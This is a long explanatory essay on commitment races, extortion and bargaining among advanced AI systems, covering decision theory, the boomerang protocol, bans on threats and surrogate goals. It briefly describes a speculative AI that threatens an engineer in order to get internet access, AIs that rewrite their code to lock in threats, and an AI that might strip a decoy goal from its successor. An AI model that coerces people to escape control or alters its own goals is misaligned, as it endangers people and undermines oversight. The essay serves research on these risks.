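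Each AI could add a safety clause to its commitment, so that it claims 60% but falls back to 40% if the other has made a clashing commitment. If both include the clause, both fall back and split the resource equally. But an AI that expects its rival to include the clause does better to leave it out, because the rival will then fall back and let it have 60%. If both leave it out, they fight.

The payoffs are the same as in the original table, with "60% with a safety clause" in place of "40%". The AIs now race to commit without the clause instead of racing to commit to the higher demand. If the clause committed an AI to accept whatever was left over, its rival could claim 99%. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason why AIs that can make conditional commitments might still choose unconditional ones. Renegotiation programs are meant to handle clashes without rewarding higher demands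 in this way.

### Two standards of fairness

Agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in the same position. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think for a while about commitment races and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other, more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

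The two solutions are well-known ways to divide the gains from a deal. Suppose agents 1 and 2 get payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂ between 0 and 1, with *u*₂ at most 2 − 2*u*₁, and both get 0 if they make no deal. The agents could, for example, be dividing a resource that agent 1 always wants more of, while agent 2 is fully satisfied with half.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two payoffs. If *u*₂ is at its limit of 2 − 2*u*₁, the product is *u*₁(2 − 2*u*₁), which is largest when agent 1 gets 1/2 and agent 2 gets 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have got from any deal. Each could have got 1, so the payoffs must be equal, and setting *u*₁ equal to 2 − 2*u*₁ gives 2/3 for both.

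| | Agent 1's share of the resource | Agent 2's share of the resource | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

Both standards are reasonable. Mathematicians have proved that each is the only solution that satisfies a short list of conditions. The two lists differ in one condition, and no proof shows which of the two alternatives matters more. The list for the Nash solution requires that the outcome stay the same if an option the parties would not have chosen disappears. The list for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead requires that an agent never end up worse off when the options improve in that agent's favour.

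Suppose that agent 1 adopts the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and agent 2 the Nash standard. Agent 1 claims a payoff of 2/3, but the Nash standard entitles it to only 1/2. Agent 2 claims a payoff of 1, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard entitles it to only 2/3. Together they claim seven sixths of the resource. If each punishes the other for claiming too much, they fight, although both believe they are asking only for what is fair.

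If the two agents had adopted each other's standards, together they would have claimed only five sixths of the resource and had nothing to fight over. In this example, they clash only when each holds the standard that favours it. But an agent choosing between two respectable standards has an obvious reason to pick the one that gives it more.

Milder punishment would reduce the damage. DiGiovanni discusses a policy of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. If agent 1 claimed 2/3, agent 2 could accept with a probability just under 3/4. Agent 1 would then expect slightly less than the 1/2 that agent 2 considers fair, so it would have no reason to make the claim. If it did so anyway, they would fight about a quarter of the time instead of always.

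DiGiovanni replies that this solves the problem only if agent 1 responds to agent 2's policy. Agent 1 may have committed itself without learning that policy, just as agent 2 chose its policy without waiting to learn what agent 1 would claim. The alternative is to hope that nearly all capable agents settle on the same policy. DiGiovanni doubts they will, because even agents that share a decision theory can differ in how they model a negotiation and which rivals they have learned from.

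The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that each side start with the outcome it considers fair and work down a list of alternatives, each slightly worse for the other side and even worse for itself. Unless one side has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than fighting. An agent doesn't gain by demanding more, because each step down its rival's list leaves it worse off.

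DiGiovanni likes these properties but thinks some agents would refuse to take part. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is confident that its human-friendly rival would back down in an ordinary confrontation. The paperclip maker may opt out because it expects the rival to demand more once the rival knows that the worst kind of conflict won't happen. The rival could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the paperclip maker had refused, which is difficult.

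### Would advanced AI systems avoid the race?

Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not be true of AI systems, which could make devastating commitments just by altering their code and could more easily convince others that they would keep them. Some would be harder to retaliate against than any human. They might also care less about reputation, either because a single threat could be so damaging or because they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He adds that people do threaten and fight each other where no authority stops them, and that the AI systems we build should be less inclined to do so than we are.

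The first two replies matter most, and they depend on technology that mostly doesn't exist yet. Changing an AI system's code binds the system only if nobody can undo the change, and convinces others only if they can verify the change. Until that technology exists, AI systems will have some of the same trouble making commitments as people do.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for other bad arguments for acting quickly, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it.

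A more ambitious objection is that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could solve the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that there is no real time pressure. An agent needs to commit only before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has done so much thinking that simulating it would take more computation than others can spare. On this view, neither deadline is urgent, so a superintelligence could refuse to look at its rivals until it had thought everything through.

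The author also proposed a graded form of punishment that would keep a clash from becoming a disaster. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie and initially take half each. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each round leaves both with less and so causes another, but the rounds get smaller and the agents end up with 47% each. Without the extra half point, an agent could claim 70% at no risk, because it would always keep at least 49%.

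By the same rule, two claims of 60% would leave each agent with 20%, which is a large loss but still better than nothing.

The author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might benefit from adding an exception to its policy and yielding to any rival that bound itself to an extreme demand before the rival could have known about the exception. Adding the exception wouldn't create more such rivals, since they acted without knowing about it, and yielding to them is better than fighting. But if other agents reason this way, an agent that blindly binds itself to an extreme demand will win after all, so agents again have a reason to race to commit first.

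Another commenter argued that refusing still helps, because it punishes the earlier decision to make the binding demand. If unfair agents often turn themselves into something that can't negotiate, others will learn to suspect everything that can't negotiate and refuse it too. The author thought this might be a better explanation of why races end fairly, but was less certain that they do end fairly. The only part of the original solution that survived was the claim that graded punishment can keep a small overlap between demands from escalating.

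In the comments on his *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto gives a general reason to doubt that more intelligence would be enough. As a Go player improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of oneself doesn't, because the copy improves as well. He thinks bargaining is more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a bit more. One would need a further reason to think that cooperation improves faster.

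AI systems may also become powerful enough to do great harm before they become good at bargaining. Still, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Fair demands are usually safer than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. But he thinks people are too confident that smart agents will avoid such conflict.

### Updateless decision theories

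Some decision theorists think a well-designed agent would not need to race. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned the details of its situation, rather than choosing the best action given everything it now knows. If it would have been wise to commit in advance to refusing a threat, the agent refuses, even though it never made the commitment. It therefore seems to get the benefits of committing early while still having time to think.

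DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, provided that an agent can follow such a theory under pressure and convince others that it does. For example, an agent that had only thought of the Nash solution could later take the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution into account. But it would still have a reason not to let its claim depend on its rival's, because the rival could exploit that dependence.

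If two updateless agents both reason like this, each chooses as though it didn't know what the other had claimed. They are back in the game with the 40% and 60% claims, and each will claim 60% if, before learning the other's claim, it thought the other was more than 80% likely to settle for less. Both agents may have started with that belief, in which case both will claim 60%.

Soto describes this as a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better in some situations but becomes exploitable in others. No rule for when to allow this works whatever the agent believes. The agent has to decide using its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with, before it has learned whether those beliefs are any good. Agents with different priors can therefore adopt policies that clash, much as agents with different standards of fairness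 do.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant, because new information doesn't make it abandon the policy it would have wanted to follow. Soto agreed, and said that his own argument doesn't require the agent to avoid information. The agent can know what its rival has claimed, but if it decided beforehand not to act on that knowledge, the clash still happens.

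Another commenter suggested that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but not about what it works out by thinking, so that thinking clearly would never put it at a disadvantage. Soto replied that the line between the two kinds of information isn't sharp. He was more worried that other agents might not follow the same rule and might exploit those that did. The commenter was willing to accept some losses in exchange for a decision theory that avoided these problems.

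Soto thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, because of the values and habits of thought that agents happen to have, but he rejects the idea that updatelessness guarantees this safety.

Agents may also race to become updateless. Kokotajlo says becoming updateless is like making "a bunch of commitments all at once", and the Center on Long-Term Risk treats the decision to follow an updateless decision theory as a commitment. When Kokotajlo first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

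### The boomerang protocol

Commitments can be dangerous when they take effect before anyone can check them, and one remedy is to delay them. The proposed *boomerang* protocol would do this through a shared system for making commitments, such as the Ethereum network or a powerful international body. The system would record when each party publishes its commitment and make it binding only after a fixed waiting period, during which the party could still cancel it.

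Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. Each loses 100 if they crash. A driver who swerves loses 20, and a driver who stays on course while the other swerves gains 10. One second into the game, Alice commits to staying on course. Bob makes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Normally they would crash, but under the protocol both commitments remain provisional for a minute.

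Before the minute is up, each party sends the system a sealed decision to keep or cancel its commitment. The seal is a cryptographic code that hides the decision but lets everyone check afterwards that it hasn't changed. Only the party that committed later can make its decision depend on the other's. Bob committed later, so he can decide to cancel his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice keeps hers, so Bob cancels his and swerves.

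A further rule allows a better deal. During the waiting period, Bob could propose that they both stop, that he publicly declare Alice the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. Alice would then get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice can refuse, and the deal works only if Bob lets her decision depend on whether he carries out his offer.

The protocol still rewards Alice for being one second faster, so the parties race to publish first. It is meant to limit racing to that opening moment, but several of its rules exist only because delay creates new races. If the parties could shorten the waiting period, they would race to become bound first, so nobody can shorten it. If they could seal their decisions immediately, they would race to do so, because a quick seal would suggest that a party did not intend to cancel. The system may therefore have to make them wait before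 sealing too. Late offers are also a problem, because a party can keep rejecting them in the hope of something better until there is no time left to make another.

These rules don't force Bob to give way. He might stay on course because he hopes Alice will lose her nerve, or because he wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The parties could also try to get around the secrecy. The protocol discourages them from revealing their decisions early, because anyone who can prove what a party decided can cancel its commitment. But a party could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal it and keep the proof. Others would then believe the announcement but lack the proof they need to cancel the commitment.

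For the two 60% claims, a waiting period longer than verification takes would let each AI see the other's claim before either became binding, and the AI that claimed later could lower its claim to 40%. This works only if both AIs use the system, because an AI that privately alters its own code is bound immediately. Getting everyone to use one system is probably the hardest part of the proposal, and it would be easier before any actor knows that it could win the races without it.

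## Refusing to concede, and outlawing threats

The boomerang protocol protects nobody until both sides join it. A target can instead act alone by adopting a policy of never conceding to extortion and making sure potential threateners know about it. Like A in the earlier example, a threatener that is sure the target will refuse has no reason to make the threat.

B may struggle to keep to the policy once a threat has arrived, because it may then lose 50 by refusing but only 10 by conceding. Baumann suggests in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that a target can deliberately give itself more to lose by conceding. It might announce publicly that it will never give in, as the United States does about ransom demands from terrorists, so that giving in would damage its credibility. B would have to stake more than 40 on such a pledge. It would then lose more than 50 in all by conceding, so refusing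 would be better even if A were certain to carry out the threat.

A target can also try not to hear the threat. The review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's example of a firm that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency, so it is unavailable to hear its debtors' pleas or threats. This helps only if the threatener knows the message won't get through.

### The case from decision theory

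Some decision theorists think a rational agent would refuse to give in to threats even without a pledge binding it to do so. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss a case of "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. To avoid losing the $1 million herself, she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

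*Causal decision theory*, the most popular theory of rational choice among philosophers, ranks acts by what they would cause. When the demand arrives, the program is already running, so paying $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million is clearly better than refusing. The blackmailer can predict this reasoning, which makes anyone who follows it a good target.

*Functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and the right decision as the output that would lead to the best result. A good predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so its prediction matches the decision, just as two working calculators give the same answer to a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it is a mistake to imagine the victim refusing while an accurate prediction of payment stays in place. If the function's output were "refuse", the blackmailer would have foreseen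 it and left the victim alone. The victim therefore refuses, even after receiving the demand.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes targets refusers by mistake. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, while a victim known to pay loses $1,000. At 0.1%, the average losses are equal. Refusing is better as long as the error rate is below the demand divided by the harm, which is 1 in 5 for A and B, but only 1 in 50 if A can do 500 of harm. For a given demand, then, greater threatened harm means the blackmailer must predict more accurately for refusal to be the better policy.

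Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes a family of similar theories and applies them to software. It imagines an autonomous organisation, run by code that anyone can inspect, which never gives in to blackmail. The refusal follows from the general method by which the code evaluates every decision, not from a special rule added by the programmers. Yudkowsky makes the same case more bluntly in a remark quoted in the post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since behaving like a rock is easy. An agent gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not to threats.

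In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls the theory's advice on blackmail insane. He thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 if it would save you from ruin and you are certain never to be in such a position again. People who refuse to pay may be less likely to face blackmail, he argues, but once you are facing it, not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

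Schwarz also doubts that refusers do better overall. A person who has already received the demand does much better by paying. Over a lifetime, a known refuser may receive fewer demands, but that depends on who else is around, and someone might set out to punish people who follow functional decision theory. He adds that pride works just as well, since a causal decision theorist who would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit will also refuse, and blackmailers who know this will stay away. An AI developer could therefore get a system to refuse by shaping what it cares about, without a new decision theory, although a system that values revenge might start conflicts of its own.

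Even supporters of logical decision theory haven't yet derived the result they want, that agents following it refuse to give in to threats. Arbital gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player can also press a button that lowers both players' payoffs by 100. Player 1 moves first and follows causal decision theory. Player 2 follows a logical decision theory and adopts the policy of defecting if player 1 cooperates and pressing the button otherwise. Player 1 foresees this and cooperates, so the extortion succeeds. But a cleverer player 1 could examine how player 2 chooses its policy, and bind itself to press the button unless player 2 cooperates unconditionally. Player 2 would then surrender if it followed the decision formula theorists have written so far.

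Arbital holds that player 2 should refuse, or at least refuse often enough that the threatener doesn't gain from the threat, but it calls a general derivation of this an open problem. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann imagines two agents that can read each other's code, and he doesn't settle the question either. The threatener may foresee a refusal and hold back, but it seems just as plausible that the threatener commits itself first and the target, reading this, gives in. It is therefore still a conjecture that rational agents would never concede.

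### Conceding just rarely enough

A target can make threats unprofitable without refusing every time, by using the kind of graded refusal that DiGiovanni discusses for unfair demands. The same method works in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

Arbital credits Yudkowsky with suggesting that, when two players split $10, a responder who thinks $5 is fair should accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. The responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who would keep $6 expects about $4.99. The responder accepts $3 about 71% of the time, which gives the proposer about $4.98 on average. The proposer therefore never gains by offering less than $5, and players with slightly different ideas of fairness still make a deal most of the time.

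Extortion calls for much less generosity because a threatener, unlike a proposer who offers an honest split, deserves to gain nothing. A threatener who demands *d*, with a threat that costs *c* to carry out, loses money on average if the target concedes with a probability below *c*/(*c* + *d*). For A's threat, this threshold is one in six, so A expects to lose 0.2 if B concedes 15% of the time.

If A makes the threat anyway, B expects to lose 44 (15% of 10 plus 85% of 50). That is slightly less than the 50 it would lose by always refusing, but far more than the 10 it would lose by always conceding. The softer policy helps much more against small demands.

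| A's demand | Highest rate at which B can concede without rewarding A | B's expected loss at that rate if A threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 43.3 |
| 40 | 4.8% | 49.5 |

B also has to know how much A would lose by carrying out the threat. If A would lose only 0.5, a policy of conceding 15% of the time would give A an expected profit of about 1.1. A target unsure of this loss should assume it is small. Against a threatener with almost nothing to lose, the target would have to concede so rarely that the policy would be nearly the same as never conceding.

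The softer policy needs just as firm a commitment as outright refusal. If B's random draw comes up "refuse", B would still rather pay 10 than lose 50. Outsiders also have to believe the odds, which they can't check by watching a single encounter. An AI system could publish its code and take its random numbers from a public source, but most human negotiators could not do anything similar.

### When firmness produces more executed threats

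Suppose 100 actors like A could each threaten B. If B always concedes, each demands 10, and B loses 1,000 without anyone carrying out a threat. If B never concedes, perhaps 90 of them make no threat, and the other 10 make threats and carry them out. B then loses 500, half as much as it would by always conceding.

But the number of executed threats has risen from none to 10. Conceding would only have moved resources from B to the threateners, while refusing destroys 520 units in total, including the threateners' own losses. B does better by refusing as long as fewer than 20 of the 100 threats are executed. For everyone combined, refusing is worse if even one threat is executed, unless conceding has bad effects beyond the transfer, such as encouraging more threats or enriching people who will misuse the money. The harm may also fall on someone who has no say in the decision. In Moorhouse and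 MacAskill's example, Bob chooses whether to concede, but the animals suffer if he refuses.

Some threateners will go ahead anyway because, as in a commitment race, they bound themselves before they could learn of the policy or without checking for one. Yudkowsky's comparison with a rock applies to threateners too. Conceding to them might encourage more actors to commit blindly, but refusing doesn't prevent the harm that existing commitments will cause.

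A policy of refusing to concede can fail to deter threats if others can't read it or don't believe it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann mentions an argument that the less perceptive party can have the advantage. An advanced AI may be able to predict people very well while they find it opaque. A person who has sincerely resolved to refuse can then count on the AI to recognize this. The same transparency would help a person who had sincerely resolved to carry out a threat.

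Resolve can also fail under pressure. In a scenario that Baumann calls speculative, an AI tells an engineer to connect it to the internet and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it takes over the world anyway. The threat is not very credible, because the AI might have no reason to carry it out once it had won. Baumann still suspects that a superintelligent AI could make most people give in if they hadn't prepared. A threatener that knows how often people give in may reasonably threaten even a target with a strict policy of refusing.

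A threatener can also misjudge its target. An actor that makes many small threats will learn from such mistakes, but one that makes a single enormous threat may not get another chance.

Finally, some actors gain from doing the harm. If a reputation for ruthlessness gains A more than it loses by making and carrying out the threat, B cannot deter A even by never conceding. An actor that enjoys the harm doesn't need to make a demand. If it offers to stop in return for payment, it may not be committing extortion, because it had its own reason to do the harm. Refusing to pay such an actor does not deter it and ensures that the harm happens.

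### What counts as a threat

A target that refuses all threats therefore has to know which demands are threats. A tenant who ignored every warning of unpleasant consequences would soon lose the apartment, because a landlord has good reason to evict someone who won't pay rent. Ordinary disputes show why Baumann calls his own baseline, the default option, a vague notion.

Suppose a worker earns 60, produces 100 for her employer and could earn 50 elsewhere. She says she will stop work unless her pay rises to 80. If the baseline is that she carries on at 60, stopping would cost her 10 and the employer 40, and her demand for 20 more looks like extortion. If the baseline is that nobody owes anyone work, any wage between 50 and 100 leaves both sides better off, and she is bargaining over her wage. The payoffs are the same in both descriptions. Most people accept strikes because they think workers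 are free to withhold their labour.

Boycotts are just as hard to classify, because customers can have different motives for the same act. A customer who no longer wants to buy from a company that mistreats animals is following her own preferences. Another would happily keep buying but stops to change the company's behaviour, which leaves both her and the company worse off. The company sees the same lost sale in both cases. One contributor to a discussion of the online essay *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* made a similar point about marriage: someone who really wants a divorce may accept money to stay. By the same reasoning, a spouse who wants to stay and talks of divorce only to get the money is making a threat.

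The contributor concluded that the baseline depends on what people expect of each other or think they ought to do. Selling food is ordinary trade, but it becomes extortion when the buyers are so poor that the seller ought to give it to them. Similarly, if a rich country says it will end food aid unless the recipient changes its policies, the recipient may consider this extortion while the donor considers it a condition on a gift. Whether the donor owed the aid is a moral question, and two AI systems with different values could still disagree about it after studying the facts for a long time.

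Military deterrence is harder still. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends a plan in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems to endanger their survival. A state that would sabotage the project anyway for its own safety is only announcing its intentions, but one that would otherwise leave the project alone and threatens sabotage to win a concession is engaged in extortion. The rival can't easily tell which it faces, and ignoring all threats would be dangerous if the state really intended to sabotage the project.

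Parties can also manipulate the baseline. Suppose A builds a factory that earns it 1 and pollutes B's land at a cost of 50. Running the factory is now in A's interest, so A's offer to close it for 10 looks like a trade, though A may have built it only to be paid to close it. A group that changes its own values to be paid, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, does the same thing more directly.

Targets can abuse the distinction too. They can call another party's ordinary refusal to deal on their terms a threat, or use their own refusals to extract more. Arbital points out that if a proposer in the Ultimatum Game follows causal decision theory and knows that the responder will reject any offer except $9, the proposer's best choice is to offer $9. The responder makes no explicit threat and needs only the same firmness that protects a target from blackmail.

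### What present law forbids

Courts have long had to draw this line. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in Forethought's essay that threatening to commit a crime, especially violence, is often itself a crime. Blackmail is harder to define because the threatened act may be legal. A person may usually publish an embarrassing truth about someone, and may ask that person for money, but offering silence in return for money can be a crime. England's Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that there are reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. The word "proper" leaves much of the baseline to shared social standards.

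The law of duress applies to the concession, not the threat. If one party signs a contract because an improper threat left it with no reasonable alternative, a court can usually release it from the contract. This can deter threats without further punishment. Suppose targets concede half of the time and courts make A give back the 10 in a fraction *r* of those cases. A's expected gain is then 4 − 5*r*, so A loses on average by threatening once the courts recover more than 80% of what it takes. Recovery doesn't help a target that refused and suffered the harm.

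These laws protect people from most of the threats they are likely to face, but might not cover the largest ones. Legal definitions of blackmail usually involve harm to the victim. Alice might threaten to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them. If she carries out the threat, the animals suffer, but Bob may suffer no injury that a court would recognise. If the mistreatment is legal, a law against threatening crimes doesn't apply either. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that no legal system has drawn the line in a way that rules out value-destroying threats, and take this as a sign that drawing it objectively may be very difficult.

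### A ban between AI-backed actors

Most actors seem to have good reason to agree to a ban. If targets concede half the time, A gains 4 and B loses 30 from a threat on average. An actor that could be on either side then gains from a ban unless it thinks it has at least an 88% chance of being the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that extortion destroys value on average, so an actor that doesn't know which side it will be on has an interest in preventing it.

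Baumann adds that some agents might refrain from extortion even without a ban. An *updateless* agent could reason that it was originally as likely to be a target as a threatener, and that if it makes threats, others who reason in the same way will too. With the figures above, it would lose an average of 13 per encounter under this policy. It may therefore hold back even after learning that it is the stronger party, if its decisions are closely linked to theirs.

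It is harder to agree on a ban when threats usually work. If every target conceded, each threat would only transfer 10 from the target to the threatener, and any actor that expected to be the threatener more than half the time would lose from a ban. The strongest actors may well expect this, and they are the ones a ban most needs to restrain. Those who do want a ban may also hope that others will do the work. Baumann compares work against extortion to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute.

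Moorhouse and MacAskill say in Forethought's essay that it isn't obvious that a legal system which reliably prevented value-destroying threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides, so they don't think the danger is limited to a world without law. Besides the difficulty of drawing the line, they note that a majority can outlaw activities that only a minority values. A majority writing rules on threats might likewise leave out threats against things that only a minority cares about. Baumann thinks these minorities would be safer if people condemned extortion itself, because people who object only to particular harms may not mind a threat against values they don't share.

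A ban would also have to penalize making a threat, not just carrying it out. A penalty only for carrying out threats makes them less attractive in advance, but an actor that has already bound itself will do the harm and incur the penalty as well. In the example, the expected penalty for making the threat would have to exceed 4 for A, so if inspectors caught only one threat in ten, the penalty itself would have to exceed 40.

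Catching threats between AI systems could be difficult because a threat doesn't need a message. If B can read A's code and see that A will punish a refusal, A has already threatened B. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what AI systems are bound to do, and check any private changes to their code before those changes took effect. They would also need to distinguish a commitment to extort from a commitment to retaliate against extortion, though the two may look almost identical in the code.

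Somebody then has to impose the penalty. Baumann suggests that the prospect of retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today, and that keeping all future agents vulnerable enough for penalties to deter them would help. Penalties would not deter an actor that can do great harm at little risk to itself. An enforcer strong enough to control such an actor would have to bind itself to carry out punishments, and the other parties would need some protection if the enforcer began making demands of its own.

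## Surrogate goals as harmless targets for threats

Refusing to concede and outlawing threats can both reduce the number of threats, but neither helps much once an actor is going to carry one out. A *surrogate goal*, which is meant for that case, is an extra goal that an agent defends as firmly as its real ones, although frustrating it hurts nobody. If threateners target the surrogate goal, carrying out a failed threat does no harm.

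In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, hoping that Bob will threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, she will be horrified but alive. Few people could change their goals like this, so Baumann has in mind advanced AI systems, which could have a surrogate goal from the start.

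### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, and Oesterheld later developed the idea into a more general formal theory.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar device in Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean a risk of something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains an exact description of what humans value also contains the information needed to infer what they would hate most. An extortionist could use this information to find the most effective threat, and a cosmic ray that flipped a single sign in the AI's code could make it pursue the worst possible world.

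The obvious fix is to give the AI a decoy goal. It could maximise *V* + *W*, where *V* is human values and *W* ranks one meaningless event as the worst thing that could happen. Yudkowsky's example is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. An AI with its goals reversed would then cover the universe in such papers, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips, and an extortionist would threaten to print them.

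Yudkowsky thought this would fail. The AI would realise that the only reason anyone has to print the paper is that *W* singles it out, so the best way to prevent the disaster would be to delete *W* from its successor's goals. He suggested choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that deleting *W* would not prevent it, and giving *W* so little weight that the AI would make only a small effort to stop the event. But he preferred to have early AI systems never represent the outcomes that people consider worse than death. A commenter pointed out that such a system would have no reason to choose ordinary extinction over something far worse.

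Baumann agrees that an agent might want to drop its surrogate goal, or protect it with a second surrogate. He suggests making the agent care about keeping its present goals, though he isn't sure how to do this without also blocking changes that it should make for other reasons. An updateless agent may not need this fix, because it will keep taking threats against the surrogate goal seriously if that was the best policy to begin with.

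### How a surrogate goal changes the losses

In the earlier example, A demands 10 from B and threatens an act that would do 50 of harm to B. A loses 2 if it carries out the threat. Suppose B leaves its bargaining to an AI agent with a surrogate goal. The agent treats some harmless act as though it would do 50 of harm to B, and A would also lose 2 by carrying out this act. A can make a *default threat*, against something B really cares about, or a *surrogate threat*, against the surrogate goal. The agent concedes to either kind of threat half of the time.

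| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent concedes | +10 | −10 |
| The agent refuses and A carries out a default threat | −2 | −50 |
| The agent refuses and A carries out a surrogate threat | −2 | 0 |
| Average result of a default threat | +4 | −30 |
| Average result of a surrogate threat | +4 | −5 |

A expects to gain 4 either way. B's expected loss falls from 30 to 5, and the average value destroyed falls from 26 to 1. The remaining 1 is the average amount A spends on a pointless act that it carries out half of the time.

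The 5 that B still loses consists entirely of concessions. The surrogate goal doesn't make B harder to threaten, and A gets as much from B as before. B may want to avoid this loss by having the agent ignore surrogate threats, since refusing them does B no harm. But if A found out, it would go back to default threats, and B would again expect to lose 30. The agent therefore has to care about the harmless act, or at least be bound to respond as if it did.

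Baumann's proposal leaves A's gains unchanged because a defence that costs threateners money gives them a reason to punish anyone who adopts it. While B is still deciding whether to adopt a defence, they can only target its real interests. A surrogate goal that leaves A no worse off doesn't give A this reason to punish B. B could also adopt the surrogate goal first and a tougher policy later, so that any punishment for the tougher policy would be aimed at the surrogate.

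### When others would suffer

B's losses may be a small part of the damage. Suppose A threatens to mistreat animals, B minds this as much as a loss of 50, and the animals' suffering amounts to 500. A default threat then causes an average of 250 in animal suffering, on top of B's own loss. A surrogate threat causes no animal suffering, so B can refuse without putting the animals at risk.

However, B may not try hard enough to make the surrogate goal work. Switching A to surrogate threats saves B 25 per threat by its own reckoning, so B would not give up 30 per threat to make A switch, even though the switch would spare the animals ten times as much.

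Surrogate goals could matter a great deal at the scale that worries Moorhouse and MacAskill. If threateners spent their 1% of all resources on harmless acts, the future would keep 99% of its value, apart from any loss through concessions.

Baumann also describes a bolder version, in which the agent's surrogate goal is to prevent something its original values count as excellent. Anyone who carried out a threat would then improve the world. He thinks this version is especially brittle. The agent would also have to avoid opposing the excellent outcome in ordinary life, perhaps by opposing it only when someone brings it about as a threat.

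### What has to be true for it to work

The surrogate threat must be about as difficult and risky for A to carry out as the default threat. Alice's platinum sphere would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, so most extortionists would find it far easier to threaten her life. This difference could shrink if better mining made platinum cheap, or grow if new industrial uses made it scarce. The law may also punish death threats but not threats involving spheres. Baumann suggests choosing a rule that picks a surrogate for each situation, so that its difficulty and risk rise and fall with those of the real threat.

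For any demand, the agent must also be just as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy that meets this condition *concession-equivalent*. An agent can follow such a policy without changing what it wants in general.

Together, equal cost and an equal response should make threatening B neither more nor less attractive than before, which Baumann calls *threatener-neutrality*. Making it more attractive would encourage extortion.

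The surrogate goal has to be separate from the real ones. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could target both this goal and her survival with a single death threat. Even if her surrogate goal were to prevent the sphere from being made, he might threaten both to make it and to kill her, to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore prefers a goal that can be frustrated to any degree. For example, if Alice considers larger spheres worse, Bob can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger one.

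When no one is threatening the agent, it should ignore the surrogate goal, because any effort it puts into the goal is wasted. This is easy if the goal is to prevent a very rare event. Alice, for example, can go for years without thinking about the platinum sphere. She could also object to the sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. But the agent would then have to tell threats from honest offers, which is also a difficulty for a policy of never conceding.

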